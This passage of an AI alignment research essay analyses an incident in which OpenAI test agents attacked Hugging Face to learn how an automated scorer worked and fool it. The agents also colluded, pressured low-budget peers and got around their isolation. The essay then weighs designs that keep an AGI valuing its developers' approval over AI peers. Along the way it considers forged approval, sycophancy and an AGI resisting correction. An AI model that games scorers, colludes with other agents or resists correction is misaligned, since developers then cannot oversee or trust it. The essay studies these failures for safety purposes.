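The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds, in the short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that some wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. According to METR, agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they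 thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Agents clearly influenced one another's actions. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Participation jumped after one agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed it. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to that agent.

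The agents also developed conventions, such as announcing a "HOLD" to stop others from changing something or a "VETO" to block a plan. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had gone silent. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier plan before going ahead. At least one convention, a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them, passed to a later wave of agents.

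Influence was much stronger among the July agents than on Moltbook, even though they had less frequent contact. The July agents averaged about 58 messages and files each over some five days. On 5 February alone, about 12,400 Moltbook agents made about 438,000 comments and replies, or about 35 each. But the July agents had a shared problem, and what one agent learned could help the others.

### Why the July agents helped one another

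Shared weights explain part of this behavior. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and copies facing the same obstacle will often have the same idea. Two of them seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently within about five hours. Agents also understood very cryptic messages from one another. But shared weights alone cannot explain why hundreds of agents changed course soon after reading about a breakthrough.

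The shared task explains much of the rest. An agent whose task was impossible needed a way to fool the scorer, and so did the others. Even conventions spread because they were useful. According to its recorded reasoning, one agent copied the idea of a mailbox because the main board had become too crowded to read easily.

Training and imitation may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, and the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. They could also have learned ideas about loyalty from human text, as in the experiments where models protected other models.

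The best candidates for approval-seeking are the agents that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and put pressure on them, in one case with the words "please honor commit". Besides this apparent appeal to reputation, the message argued that the agent had nothing to lose, because it had already seen an answer that would disqualify it, and that the result would save hundreds of others. One agent decided to go ahead with an experiment after reasoning that it would help others and not itself. The agent that had first proposed such experiments later cancelled its own because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

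The agents' concern about the scorer also counts against reading the incident as a turn from developers to peers. In the cases METR saw, whenever agents reasoned about altering their records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. This resembles an AGI that pursues a reward button more than one that wants somebody to think well of it. Their developers' likely disapproval did not restrain them, but that doesn't mean they wanted other agents' approval instead.

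The logs are also limited evidence of motive. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators also could not query the main model, so they could not rerun it with one circumstance changed.

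### What logs could show about approval

Self-sacrifice alone would not prove that an agent wanted approval. Suppose volunteering for an experiment would reduce an agent's chance of passing from 50% to 30% but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group would lose 0.2 passes and gain 3. An agent that only wanted as many agents as possible to pass would volunteer, even if nobody found out.

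An agent that made a sacrifice for approval would care whether others knew about it. Investigators could therefore compare sacrifices that other agents could trace to a particular agent with equally useful anonymous ones. The July board might provide some cases, because each name on it usually referred to the same agent throughout. The clearest case would be an agent that still expected to pass, gave up that chance for something of little practical use, and did so only when an agent it admired would know. The case would be stronger if the agent's recorded reasoning mentioned what the admired agent would think, but an agent can also write such reasoning because it is playing a part.

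Evidence that peers' approval mattered would not show that it had replaced the developers' approval. The July agents expected a failing score if the scorer caught them breaking the rules, so we cannot tell the effect of disapproval from the effect of expected punishment in the logs.

Researchers could add upvotes to randomly chosen posts on Moltbook. If an agent then wrote more posts like the ones that received extra votes, the votes would very probably be the cause. The test would need agents that could remember the votes they received and whose owners let them choose their own topics. Researchers could also tell the agents that some votes came from people and others from AIs, and see which had more effect.

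## Design options for keeping developers' approval important

Programmers who gave an AGI Approval Reward could discourage it from turning to AI peers in several ways. They could specify in the code whose approval counts, or prevent AIs from triggering the social circuit. They could also encourage a kind of pride that depends less on anyone's approval, limit how often AIs judge one another, or try to earn the AGI's regard through how they treat it. Byrnes has proposed versions of some of these, mostly to address other failures. He says his plan still lacks test protocols, so the tests described below are this report's own suggestions.

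### Choosing whose approval counts

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that programmers could use ordinary video classifiers to pick the people the AGI admires. A classifier sorts its input into categories, in this case perhaps "one of our developers" and "anyone else". The AGI could watch any number of videos of other people and learn to sympathise with them without learning to want their approval, because nobody in the videos is thinking about it. It would get Approval Reward only when the classifier recognised a chosen person who seemed pleased with it. Judgements from AI peers would provide no reward, however frequent they were, because each would have a weight of zero.

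An AI peer could defeat the classifier by imitating a developer's face and voice. The AGI might also do this itself, by generating an artificial developer who was always delighted. To prevent this, developers could sign their messages with a secret key, and the reward could depend on the signature instead of the face or voice. But a signature shows only that a message came from a developer's account, so if a developer lets an AI assistant draft her comments, the AGI will learn to please the assistant.

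Peers that speak for the developers would be harder to exclude. An AI manager might truthfully report that the developers loved the AGI's plan. The AGI would then imagine their approval, which is also rewarding. The classifier cannot control what the AGI imagines, so an AI that regularly told the AGI what its developers thought could gradually replace their standards with its own. The developers could also cause this themselves by often praising a particular AI's judgement, since the AGI might adopt that AI's standards to please them.

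An accurate idea of the developers would give the AGI some protection against forged approval. Byrnes explains why with an example in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, and Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked. But Alex first has to think about the plan, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. Byrnes borrows this structure from Abram Demski, who pointed out in 2018 that an AI that maximises a person's evaluation will manipulate her, whereas an AI that judges each plan by what she would think of it now will reject plans to manipulate her.

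Byrnes also reports two difficulties that Demski saw. The imagined person can differ from the real one, and she knows no more than the real one does. If the AGI considers an exotic physics technique that its developers have never heard of, the imagined developers have no opinion about it, but imagined AI peers might. The AGI would therefore have a practical reason to consult its imagined peers on most advanced work. A reader also objected that nothing would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what was actually good. Byrnes replied that he was describing something human brains can do and had no plan to offer.

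### Self-modification and successors

Even a perfect classifier would be useless if the AGI later removed it, a risk Byrnes mentions in a footnote. He thinks an AGI built to his plans would choose to keep its motivations, if the plans worked at all, but admits he hasn't thought about it very carefully.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that people have a strong tendency, with exceptions, to resist changes in what they want. A man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that left him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. Byrnes himself avoids trying cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. An AGI that cared what its developers thought might similarly refuse to edit the classifier, and might even avoid peers it expected to change its mind. But people also welcome many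 changes in what they want, and regard them as growing wiser. The same resistance would also make a mistake permanent, because an AGI that had already turned to its peers would resist correction.

A less obvious problem arises if the AGI helps design its successor, because it would have to decide whose approval the successor should want. The AGI might understand the new system far better than its developers did, so it could sincerely consider itself the best teacher. The successor would then care about the developers only indirectly. If each generation gave the developers 90% of the weight that the previous one did, they would have 35% of their original weight after ten generations, even though no single step looked like a betrayal. A reader of Byrnes's notes suggested giving an AI a model of where a whole series of self-modifications would lead, so that it could object to the first one if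 it disliked the eventual result.

### The updating dilemma

The classifier would have to work for years while the AGI, its developers and their tools all changed. Byrnes describes a dilemma for any system that uses labelled examples to teach an AGI what to find good or bad. If the system keeps learning from new examples, the labels eventually stop matching what the programmers meant, but if it stops learning, what it has already learned loses its original meaning as the world and the AGI's ideas change.

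Suppose the programmers label every message from a developer's account as "developer". As AI assistants write more of these messages, a classifier that keeps learning will come to associate developers with the assistants' style, and may start responding to any AI that writes that way. A classifier frozen before assistants were writing the messages would avoid this, but it might have learned to recognise the particular people who were developers at the time. It could then go on responding to a former employee and ignore her replacement.

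According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, too much updating leads to specification gaming, in which the AGI exploits errors in the reward function. Too little updating leaves the AGI with concepts that may apply badly to new situations, and makes the result depend on the order in which it learned things. For example, if programmers froze the classifier a week after the AGI first met its peers, they might get a different AGI than if they had frozen it a week before.

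Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma hard to accept. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue and rely on the AGI's foresight, as he would with drifting norms. That is risky when the updates can change whose approval the AGI values, because reorientation would happen through those same updates. An AGI that was slowly coming to value its peers' opinion might use its foresight to protect that new attachment as well as its attachment to its developers.

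There may be a middle course, which Byrnes illustrates with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being, Omega, offers him a series of worsening bargains. On the first day, Omega will prevent 100,000 HIV infections if Byrnes lets it put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, Omega is offering his spouse a small bubble tea in return for vaporising a planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he refuses. He thinks that his brain learned what to feel compassion for while people were physically in front of him, and that it doesn't unlearn this in their absence because the learned detector updates only when a real person is present. The detector still responds to his thoughts the rest of the time.

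Programmers could copy this by letting the classifier learn only in sessions where they had confirmed that a developer was in the room with the AGI's camera and microphone. No amount of contact through other AIs would then change the classifier. This seems the best available answer to the dilemma, although Byrnes calls his account of the human version oversimplified. A drawback is that the classifier would learn little about how a developer wrote or sounded elsewhere if she only ever met the AGI in a secure room.

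Developers could test the classifier more directly than most other options, because they can record the reward as the AGI receives it. They could ask a team of AIs to imitate them in video, speech and writing, and to pass on invented compliments, then check which attempts produced reward. They could repeat the test after replacing half the developers and changing how the rest communicate. To test how the AGI would design a successor, they could ask it to write a reward function for a new system and check whose approval the function included. If the AGI recognised this as a test, it could write what they hoped to see. The recorded rewards would be harder to fake, provided the AGI could not alter the record.

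### Leaving AIs out of the social circuit

Byrnes prefers the broader option of tuning the AGI's detectors to people only, so any human's approval could count but no AI's would. The AGI could still care what its users and the public thought of it, and programmers would not have to revise anything when a developer changed jobs.

The AGI might learn to respond to AIs anyway, and the boundary between people and AIs may also become unclear. A customer might speak to the AGI through an animated avatar, or an AI might polish every sentence a developer writes. Programmers would have to decide whether such messages count as coming from a person.

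Excluding AIs is also a moral problem if their welfare matters. Byrnes writes that an AGI could draw what he calls the moral circle too narrowly and be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or too widely and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears that it could have spent on people. Leaving AIs out prevents the second mistake, but makes the first if some AIs can suffer. Sympathy and approval come from the same circuit, so an AGI that got no reward from AIs' praise would also feel nothing at their distress, even if it were running a million of them in miserable conditions.

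Byrnes would exclude animals too, and expects the AGI to treat them well because people want it to. He adds that people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice. Kindness might require a large sacrifice when it means leaving computers idle or work unfinished, so human wishes would protect AI workers less reliably.

Programmers might try to let AI peers trigger the AGI's Sympathy Reward but not its Approval Reward. The two drives differ only in what the other party is thinking about, so the programmers would need a reliable way to detect when a peer was thinking about the AGI, and would have to block the reward only then. The AGI would then care how its peers felt without wanting their admiration. But it could still end up opposing its developers, because sympathy for its peers would give it a reason to stop anyone from deleting them.

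Programmers could also give AIs a small weight. A reader of Byrnes's notes warned against graded moral circles, in which concern shrinks with geographical or ideological distance until it hardly protects anyone at the edge. Giving AIs a small weight would deliberately create such a circle, and programmers would have to choose the weight without knowing whether the AIs felt anything.

Recognising developers as human may also not be enough to keep their approval important to the AGI. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even people who lived among slaves and saw them suffer every day. Slaves had human faces and voices, so they should have triggered any innate detectors. The reader concluded that much of morality comes from culture. If so, a population of AIs that thought little of people could teach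 the AGI to disregard people, even if its detectors worked perfectly.

To test the exclusion, developers could send the AGI identical messages from people and from AIs, and record whether the conspecific signal came on. They would have to repeat this after the AGI had spent months working with AIs, since a learned response would take time to develop. They could also see whether the AGI would help an AI that appeared to be in distress, first when helping had no downside and then when it delayed a task. If anyone thought the other AI might really suffer, the developers should use a scripted program instead.

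### Ruling out enemies

Holding the friend–enemy parameter positive would keep the AGI from seeing its developers as enemies after a veto. Byrnes doubts that the AGI would lose anything useful without spite. It could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims, and it could work out how to stop him.

The AGI could still avoid its developers' messages or decide they were unimportant. It would also regard every peer as a friend, so a smile from an AI that another company had built to manipulate it would please it just as a developer's smile would. Programmers could instead keep the parameter positive for developers and set it to zero for AIs, but this would work only as well as the classifier that told the two groups apart.

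Byrnes worries that removing spite might damage the AGI's sense of what others feel. One reader raised a separate concern, suspecting that friendly and hostile feelings come from the same processes and that the more capable a system became, the more it would resist having only one kind. The reader offered this as a hunch about complex systems and gave no evidence from an actual one.

A reasonable test would have developers turn down a long series of the AGI's requests, some for good reasons and some arbitrarily. They would then check whether it still got reward from pleasing them and whether it had begun to contact them less. A fixed parameter should guarantee that the AGI still gets this reward, but not that it keeps contacting them as often.

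### Pride that depends less on approval

Classifiers and detectors control whose approval counts, but not what the AGI does to get it. Byrnes thinks this is the main weakness of the person-first route. Suppose Hugh is the AGI's only approval source. Whenever Hugh approved of the AGI, it had come across well to him, but it hadn't always been honest. The AGI is therefore likely to learn to come across well.

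Suppose, for example, that Hugh approves of 100 answers because they all seem honest to him, but the AGI was bluffing in ten. "Seem honest" then predicts his approval perfectly, while "be honest" would have failed to earn it in ten cases. More approval from Hugh will only strengthen the AGI's learning that it should seem honest. Programmers could try to stop the learning early, while the AGI was still earning approval by good means. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because he expects the AGI to learn how to seem honest first. Hugh's reactions depend on how the AGI comes across, so seeming honest is easier to learn from them.

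A sycophantic AGI of this kind would also be easy for AI peers to win over, because it would care about Hugh's approval but not about the standards he approved of. If it came to value its peers' approval too, and they were easier to please, it would lose nothing it valued by adopting their standards.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He hopes that an AGI's innate dislike of confusion would grow into pride in being honest, clear and insightful with others. He bases this partly on his own experience, since disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right, even if he knows the other person will think less of him. An AGI with similar pride would keep a correct answer even if 1,000 peers disliked it, and it would not flatter its developers.

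The choice of trait matters, because pride in being helpful would not have the same effect. Most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps pressing them about a mistake after they have tried to end the argument, so an AGI that modelled itself on the usual idea of a helpful person would still tell people what they wanted to hear.

AI peers would probably share more of the AGI's interests than its developers did, and the AGI might come to admire them for it. If the AGI took pride in seeking the truth, peers could keep its respect only by being honest and perceptive, and they would lose it by urging the AGI to mislead someone. An AGI that admired its peers for these qualities might be safer than one that admired its developers for being easily impressed.

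But many norms developers care about don't concern truth. An AGI could be completely honest and still agree with its peers that human review was a waste of time, and it would say so openly. Pride in truth-seeking might stop it from deleting a log, which is evidence, but might not stop it from starting a project without permission. Curiosity alone is not a safeguard either. Byrnes says a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse, and OpenAI's July agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how a scorer worked. The safety benefit would have to come from honesty towards others, which Byrnes hopes will develop from the dislike of confusion.

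Byrnes is uncertain how this design would develop. The pessimist in his staged debate is terrified of relying on such a convoluted arrangement when an AGI gains new technology, more power and the ability to modify itself. The optimist answers that nobody would have thought of the arrangement without the human example, so simpler and better designs may remain undiscovered. Byrnes would also keep some desire for real people's approval in the AGI. It needs people to share its insights with, and he associates wanting their approval with good things such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as with sycophancy. Even this design would therefore depend partly on whose approval the AGI wanted.

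Developers could test whether the AGI was honest or only seemed honest by asking it questions that it believed nobody could check, but whose answers they secretly knew. If it answered these as accurately as questions it thought were checkable, that would be good evidence of honesty. To test its honesty about its peers, developers could arrange for it to discover a flaw in a result the peers were proud of, then see whether it reported the flaw, and whether it told the developers or only the peers. Byrnes warns that a truth-seeking AGI could probably convince people of anything, so the developers should decide what result would count as a failure before they discussed it with the AGI.

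### Limiting evaluation between AIs

Developers could also change the AGI's surroundings by reducing how often AIs judge one another, delaying those judgements, or giving more judgements themselves. In the averaging model, which gives a rough idea of the effect, the population's norm settles at a distance b/w from the developers' norm, where b is a steady pull away from that norm and w is the developers' weight.

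In the invented workplace, developers give 200 judgements a day and AI peers give 144,000. The table shows the resting gap for a pull of 0.01 if w is the developers' share of all judgements. A gap of 1 means that agents never seek human review. In the last column, one developer's judgement counts as much as 200 from peers, the ratio in the earlier worked example.

| Peer judgements per day | Gap if all judgements count equally | Gap if a developer's counts 200 times as much |
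|---|---|---|
| 144,000 | 7.2 (off the scale) | 0.046 |
| 14,400 | 0.73 | 0.014 |
| 1,440 | 0.08 | 0.010 |

If all judgements count equally, agents still avoid most reviews even after a tenfold cut in peer judgements. To bring the gap down to 0.05, the developers would need a fifth of the total weight. They could get it by cutting peer judgements by a factor of 180, to 800 a day. They could instead give 36,000 judgements a day themselves, but at 20 per developer this would take 1,800 developers. Or they could make each of their judgements count 180 times as much as a peer's.

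Cutting peer evaluation is therefore most useful as insurance. The limits improve little if each agent already gives the developers' opinion great weight, and only a severe cut will be enough if it doesn't. The quality of evaluation matters as well as the quantity. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes writes that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Ten live conversations with a developer might thus do more to keep her approval important than 1,000 scores she entered on a form.

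Slowing everything down would give developers longer to notice the gap, but it would not change where the norm settled, because the pull and the correction would both happen less often. With b and w both at 0.01, the gap reaches 0.63 after 100 rounds, which takes less than two hours if a round lasts a minute and more than three months if it lasts a day. Delaying only the peers' judgements could also reduce the gap, if the pull comes from contact between peers.

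A gentler version would keep the information in peer reviews but remove expressions of approval and disapproval. A filter could pass on "three tests failed" and delete "I'm disappointed in you". The AGI would still learn about its errors, but it wouldn't learn to please the reviewer, because the reward circuit responds to apparent feelings. The filter would sometimes fail, because the AGI can guess that a peer is annoyed after rejecting its work four times.

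All such limits have drawbacks. AI reviewers catch errors that developers would miss, and an AGI that waits for people works more slowly than a rival's AGI that doesn't. Discussing a different proposal, Byrnes argues that a company would give up trillions of dollars if it kept people checking everything its AIs do. With other groups close behind, the first group to build an AGI would find it hard to be the only one adopting these limits. The agents might also get around the limits, as OpenAI's July agents got around their isolation.

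Developers could estimate w before deployment by changing a harmless norm, such as how agents write dates, and timing how fast a population adopts the new one. If the population moves halfway to the new norm in about seven rounds, w is roughly 0.1. They could then let the population's norm about human review settle and measure the resting gap, which equals b/w. With w at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 would imply a pull, b, of 0.02. Developers could use both figures to predict the effect of a limit, then impose the limit and check the prediction. The estimate of w would be too optimistic if agents followed their developers more readily on dates than on something that slowed them down.

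### Keeping the developers' standing

None of these measures would make the AGI think well of its developers. It might recognise them perfectly and hear from them often, but still regard them as unreasonable people whose opinion was not worth having. How far it still saw them as friendly, important and worth pleasing would depend partly on how they behaved.

In Fuligni and Eccles's survey, pupils who thought their parents were strict and had little say at home were more willing to break rules to keep their friends. An AGI might likewise care more about its developers' approval if they explained their refusals, kept their promises, praised good work and let it appeal against decisions. Developers could give it the final say on matters that affect only its own work, such as how it lays out code, but not on deleting logs or accepting a shutdown. Teenagers generally accept parental authority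 over safety more readily than over clothes, and an AGI might accept a similar division.

This is a long extrapolation. The survey could not show that strictness made children turn to their friends, and even if it did, strictness might not have the same effect on an AGI. The essay *endogenous alignment* points out that parents start to shape children's behaviour with rewards and punishments at about the age of one, and argues that this works because children already have instincts that make them responsive to it. An AGI would have only the drives its programmers wrote. Approval Reward might be the instinct that matters, but good parenting could also rely on attachment, fear of being alone, or years of physical dependence. The difference might also help developers, since children seem to have drives towards independence that programmers could leave out.

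Byrnes's theory separately supports some of these measures, because a developer who regularly solved the AGI's problems would seem friendlier than one who only inspected its work. But friendliness would not make the developers important to the AGI. For that, they would have to keep making real decisions about its projects and resources, not just approve whatever its AI manager recommended.

Developers may be unable to keep real stakes attached to their approval as the AGI grows more capable. A reader of Byrnes's notes proposed paying risk-averse AIs to cooperate. Byrnes replied that an offer of $500 would mean little to an AI with 100 copies on 100 servers, each copy with its own income. Unless people controlled its resources, the AI would have no special reason to care what they offered. It would likewise have one less reason to care about its developers' approval.

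The AGI might still care about its developers' approval after they lose power over it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how a fear of spiders can sustain itself. If just thinking of a spider produces strong arousal, thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may never correct the reaction. Similarly, if the AGI learned early on that its developers' opinion was momentous, that feeling might persist. Programmers could try to produce this response deliberately, but they would have to avoid making it so strong that the AGI found conversations with them unbearable.

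To test whether fair treatment keeps developers' approval important, an experiment could compare two groups of otherwise identical agents. Developers would initially refuse the same requests in both groups, but only one group would hear the reasons and be able to appeal. Both groups would need to end up with the same number of refusals, because otherwise the agents that could appeal might favor the developers just for granting more requests. AI peers would then arrive and encourage something the developers disliked. The most informative time to measure the agents' behavior would be after the developers had visibly given up their power to punish or reward them. If the fairly treated agents still resisted the peers' encouragement more often, fair treatment would have had an effect beyond fear and bargaining.

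### The case for some peer orientation

All these options assume that the developers deserve the AGI's loyalty. Byrnes has little confidence in the people likely to build a brain-like AGI. He says most groups now working towards one either dismiss the possibility that AGI could cause human extinction or think it easy to prevent. An AGI that cared only about such developers' approval might help them hide a dangerous result. Disapproval from AI peers could give it a reason to refuse.

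Peers might also enforce good norms better than developers would, since parties of similar power can catch and shame one another. As an AGI became more capable, people would find its dishonesty harder to notice, but its peers might still notice it. Keeping the AGI focused on its developers' approval would also preserve the developers' moral mistakes. Byrnes sees this as part of a general dilemma in which programmers either lock in present values and prevent moral growth, or allow values to change and can't predict what the AGI will want.

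The averaging model shows the same problem. Suppose the scale now runs from 0, where agents seek review of every risky action, to 1, where they never do. Careless developers want 0.8, and the peers steadily pull the norm toward 0, so b is −0.01. The norm settles at 0.8 + b/w. If the developers' weight is 0.2, it settles at 0.75, close to what they want. If their weight is 0.02, it settles at 0.3. Whether strengthening the developers' influence helps or does harm therefore depends on how careful they are, and the programmers who set the weight will usually believe that they are careful.

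Relying on AI peers to resist bad developers would be unwise, however. Careless developers would probably have trained most of the peers too, and copies of one model would share its faults. The July agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical, and hundreds of them took part anyway. A classifier could instead include people outside the company, such as auditors or members of the public, as additional sources of approval. These people could object to what the developers wanted, so the AGI wouldn't have to turn to other AIs.

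If programmers include AI peers, they could count the peers' disapproval but ignore their praise. Peers could then discourage the AGI from falsifying a report, but could not use praise to tempt it into anything. However, peers could also disapprove of agents that waited for human review or accepted a shutdown. The programmers would have to exclude that disapproval, which would again require a classifier that could identify what the peers disapproved of.

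Developers could use two staged conflicts to test how the AGI weighs their approval against that of its AI peers. In one, a developer would ask the AGI to falsify a safety result while its peers objected. In the other, the peers would urge it to skip a safety review while the developer objected. An AGI that always sided with the same party would fail one of the tests, so to pass both it would have to care about something besides whose approval it was getting.
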